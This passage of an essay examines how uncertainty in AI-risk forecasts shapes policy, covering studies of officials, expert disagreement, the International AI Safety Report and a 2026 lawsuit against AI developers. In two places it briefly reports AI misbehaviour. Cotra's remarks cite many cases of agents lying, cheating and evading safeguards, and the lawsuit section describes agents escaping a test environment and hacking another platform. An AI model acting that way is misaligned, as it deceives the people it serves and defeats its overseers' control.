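The participants also seemed to underestimate how uncertain the evidence was. In another part of the study, they assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw two invented results and then revised their probabilities. They gave good news more weight than bad. They also adjusted too little for the width of the margins of error, though this finding was statistically clear in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville estimate that someone with both biases who read six typical studies would end up with a 95% range 2.2 points wide, when the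 evidence justified a range of 3.2 points. The policymakers also started out more confident in their views than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

In a follow-up, online workers judged precision better from a study's sample size than from its margin of error. AI forecasters can't help readers this way, because a personal judgement about AGI has no sample size.

Officials do sometimes change policy when they learn about research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, where mayors and other officials were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs after reading them. Telling mayors that reminder letters help to collect taxes made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to send them. But few proposals for dealing with AGI are as easy to carry out as sending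 these letters, which were cheap, came with templates, and didn't require anyone else's agreement.

### Why advisers hide their doubts

If wide margins of error lose a programme money, its supporters have a reason to leave them out. The economist Charles Manski calls the result "incredible certitude". One of his main examples is a 2010 forecast by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost the US government. The office predicted that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski argues that analysts can reach such precise numbers only by making strong assumptions, and that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. He blames the people who demand single figures as well as the analysts who supply them. He retells a story in which President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle.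 Give me a number" to an economist who had offered him a range.

In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff gives other reasons why experts don't express their uncertainty. Some think that putting a number on their doubts would imply more precision than they have. Others assume that the doubts are obvious, or that officials wouldn't understand them. Some expect to be punished for candour, and some have never learned how to express uncertainty in a standard form.

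Fischhoff uses a survey from October 2005, when avian flu was spreading, to show how people can misread experts who express worry without giving odds. Most public health experts saw about a 10% chance that the virus would begin to pass efficiently between people within three years. Experts in technology, who had to plan for a pandemic, gave much higher odds. Fischhoff suspects that they had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed that the event was likely. The health experts were worried because the virus might kill 15% of those infected, which made even a 10% chance alarming. When no pandemic came, anyone who thought the health experts had predicted one could accuse them of raising a false alarm. Someone who hears Hinton's alarm about AI without his figure of 10% to 20% could likewise overestimate how likely he thinks the danger is.

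Fischhoff wants officials to explain what decision they face, ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values and a few in between, and protect those who answer candidly.

Explaining the decision shows how much precision the official needs. Suppose a safeguard would cost $2 billion now and prevent a $20 billion loss if AGI arrived within five years. It pays for itself on average if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 10%, since 10% of $20 billion is $2 billion. A witness who puts the chance between 15% and 60% is very unsure, but every value in that range supports buying the safeguard. A range of 5% to 20% is more precise but less helpful, because it includes values on both sides of 10%. Before objecting that a forecast is too vague, a legislator should check whether a more precise one would change the vote.

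### Whether risk numbers should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of AI's existential risk don't meet even this modest standard. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the premise that a democratic government owes people good reasons before it restricts what they do. A probability can be a good reason if it comes from the frequency of similar events, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar past events and no such theory for human extinction caused by AI, so the estimates rest only on the forecasters' own judgement.

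Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record makes a forecaster's estimate of existential risk reliable, because a forecaster can be accurate about ordinary events and still greatly exaggerate rare ones. Under squared-error scoring, someone who gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million will almost always lose only 0.01² = 0.0001 points. That forecaster could overstate the danger ten thousandfold on hundreds of questions with little effect on their overall score. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that are worth having even if the existential risk is negligible.

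Their advice makes most sense for expensive measures. If honest estimates of a risk run from nearly zero to 50%, a government can't use them to decide whether to adopt a safeguard that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 10%. But a government that rejects the safeguard because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as though the risk were below 10%, and its reasons for assuming that may be no better than the estimates.

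In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had more sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than most people who share her worries, although she strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they would help a jury reach the truth. Rules like these make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet in 1896, about 80 years before scientists broadly agreed. Yet Cotra expects that if governments stopped relying so heavily on established science, they would be more likely to adopt vaccine bans and other crank policies than careful rules for AI.

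She also thinks waiting for proof could be fatal, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In an experiment by METR, AI tools from early 2025 appeared to slow programmers down slightly. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed the tasks they submitted, because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

Cotra hopes that scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time. She notes that researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards, whereas they once had to argue about whether anyone would build agents at all. This is the most practical part of her reply, because such examples could satisfy people who reject all subjective probabilities. But the examples show only that AI systems misbehave, not how likely a catastrophe is. She calls agreement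 in time only "a shot", and a commenter asked how likely she thought it was.

### A common report for governments

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the main attempt to give governments a shared account of the evidence. More than 30 countries have nominated experts to advise on it. The 2026 edition describes several paths that AI could take up to 2030, from a slowdown to rapid acceleration, without settling on a single forecast or recommending policies. It reports that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. It also warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait.

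This format lets governments that disagree about AI accept the same document, but a minister still has to decide which path to prepare for. Forecasts that state disagreement can also go out of date. By September 2026, AI had already passed the report's FrontierMath forecast for 2030.

The report's influence on policy is hard to establish because a government can help produce such a report, praise it at a summit and cite it in a speech without changing any decision. Evidence of influence would be a law or budget that officials would have written differently without the report.

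### What local officials expect

Two surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships suggest that many take a position on regulating AI before they feel informed about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Over that year, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Yet across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, and 30% felt well enough informed.

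Most respondents expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050. They were less sure about other effects. 26% said they didn't know how AI would affect international conflict, and 22% said the same about the American economy. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be bad rose from 35% to 55% between the surveys.

Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but wanted different policies. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans supported regulation. A better forecast alone won't resolve a policy disagreement between groups that already agree on what will probably happen. But Republican support had risen from 43% a year earlier, so party loyalty didn't keep their views from changing. ChatGPT may have changed more minds than any forecast, although the survey can't separate its effect from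 that of other events that year.

Local officials mostly don't decide national AI policy, and 57% of those surveyed thought it unlikely that their own governments would make AI-related policy in the next few years. They also face no consequences for supporting regulation in a survey. An official who had to enforce a rule, or explain to voters why a company had left town, might want firmer evidence first.

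### Warnings that became evidence in court

A developer whose warnings people believe may face a different problem from one nobody trusts. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders.

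The plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. They also quote Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." They treat these statements as credible, adding, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

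The claim rests on a California law against unfair business practices. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Besides the warnings, they cite real incidents, including one in July in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform.

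No trial has tested these allegations. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) covered the case on 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. It is too early to say whether the quotations will matter legally. A judge could decide that a forecast of future harm isn't evidence of an unlawful act today, and the incidents may matter much more.

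Meta is a defendant in the suit even though the statement the plaintiffs quote from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gives no probability. The statement mentions concerns about misuse and about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence. The plaintiffs also use the developers' ignorance against them, arguing that companies can't protect the public from systems they don't fully understand. Admitting ignorance could therefore help a plaintiff as much as giving a probability such as 25% does.

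Lawyers may now advise executives to say less about risk, which would leave legislators worse informed. But silence is legally risky too, particularly for a company selling shares, because American investors can sue over serious risks that a share filing leaves out. Companies that warn of danger can also expect accusations of hypocrisy. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of other firms signed a letter about the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks, one of the plaintiffs accused them, in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, of fighting to weaken safeguards at the same time.

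### Delay, precaution or excuse

The experiments with officials best support the view that uncertainty delays action. When Friedman and colleagues replaced words with percentages, officials became more willing to wait, and when Vivalt and Coville widened the margins of error, officials moved money from a programme to research. However, inaction was the default in both experiments. With AI, waiting could mean postponing a law or the next model, so people who agree to "wait for more information" may want opposite things. Irving cites the unresolved debates about AI as a reason to pause its development, while a company could cite the same debates as a reason not to regulate it.

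There is less evidence that uncertainty leads governments to take precautions. Local officials' support for regulation is consistent with this idea, since many of them felt uninformed, but Hatz and colleagues didn't ask whether uncertainty was the reason for that support. Members of the public who read a predicted date for when AI would affect jobs became more worried but not more supportive of government action.

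Governments probably use uncertainty to justify what they already wanted to do, though this is hard to prove in a particular case. Fischhoff observes that leaders may exaggerate their confidence to win an argument, as the British government did over Iraq's weapons, or exaggerate their doubts to avoid responsibility. Other goals and election results can also influence policy more than forecasts do. ABC News reports that President Trump, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and that Congress may take up regulation because the Democrats have won control of it.

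Asking officials what evidence would persuade them to act is one way to tell whether they are using uncertainty as an excuse. An official who is honestly waiting for evidence should be able to name a result, such as an AI system passing a particular test, and say what they would do if it happened. An official who can't name one, or who names a new one each time AI achieves the last, is probably making an excuse.

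Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would separate these explanations in the case of AI. Researchers could give officials either a single year for AGI's arrival, a range around that year or a refusal to name a date, then ask them to divide a budget between immediate safeguards, research and unrelated needs. They would have to record beforehand what each official wanted to do about AI. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish an official who chose research because the date was uncertain from one who had opposed safeguards all along.
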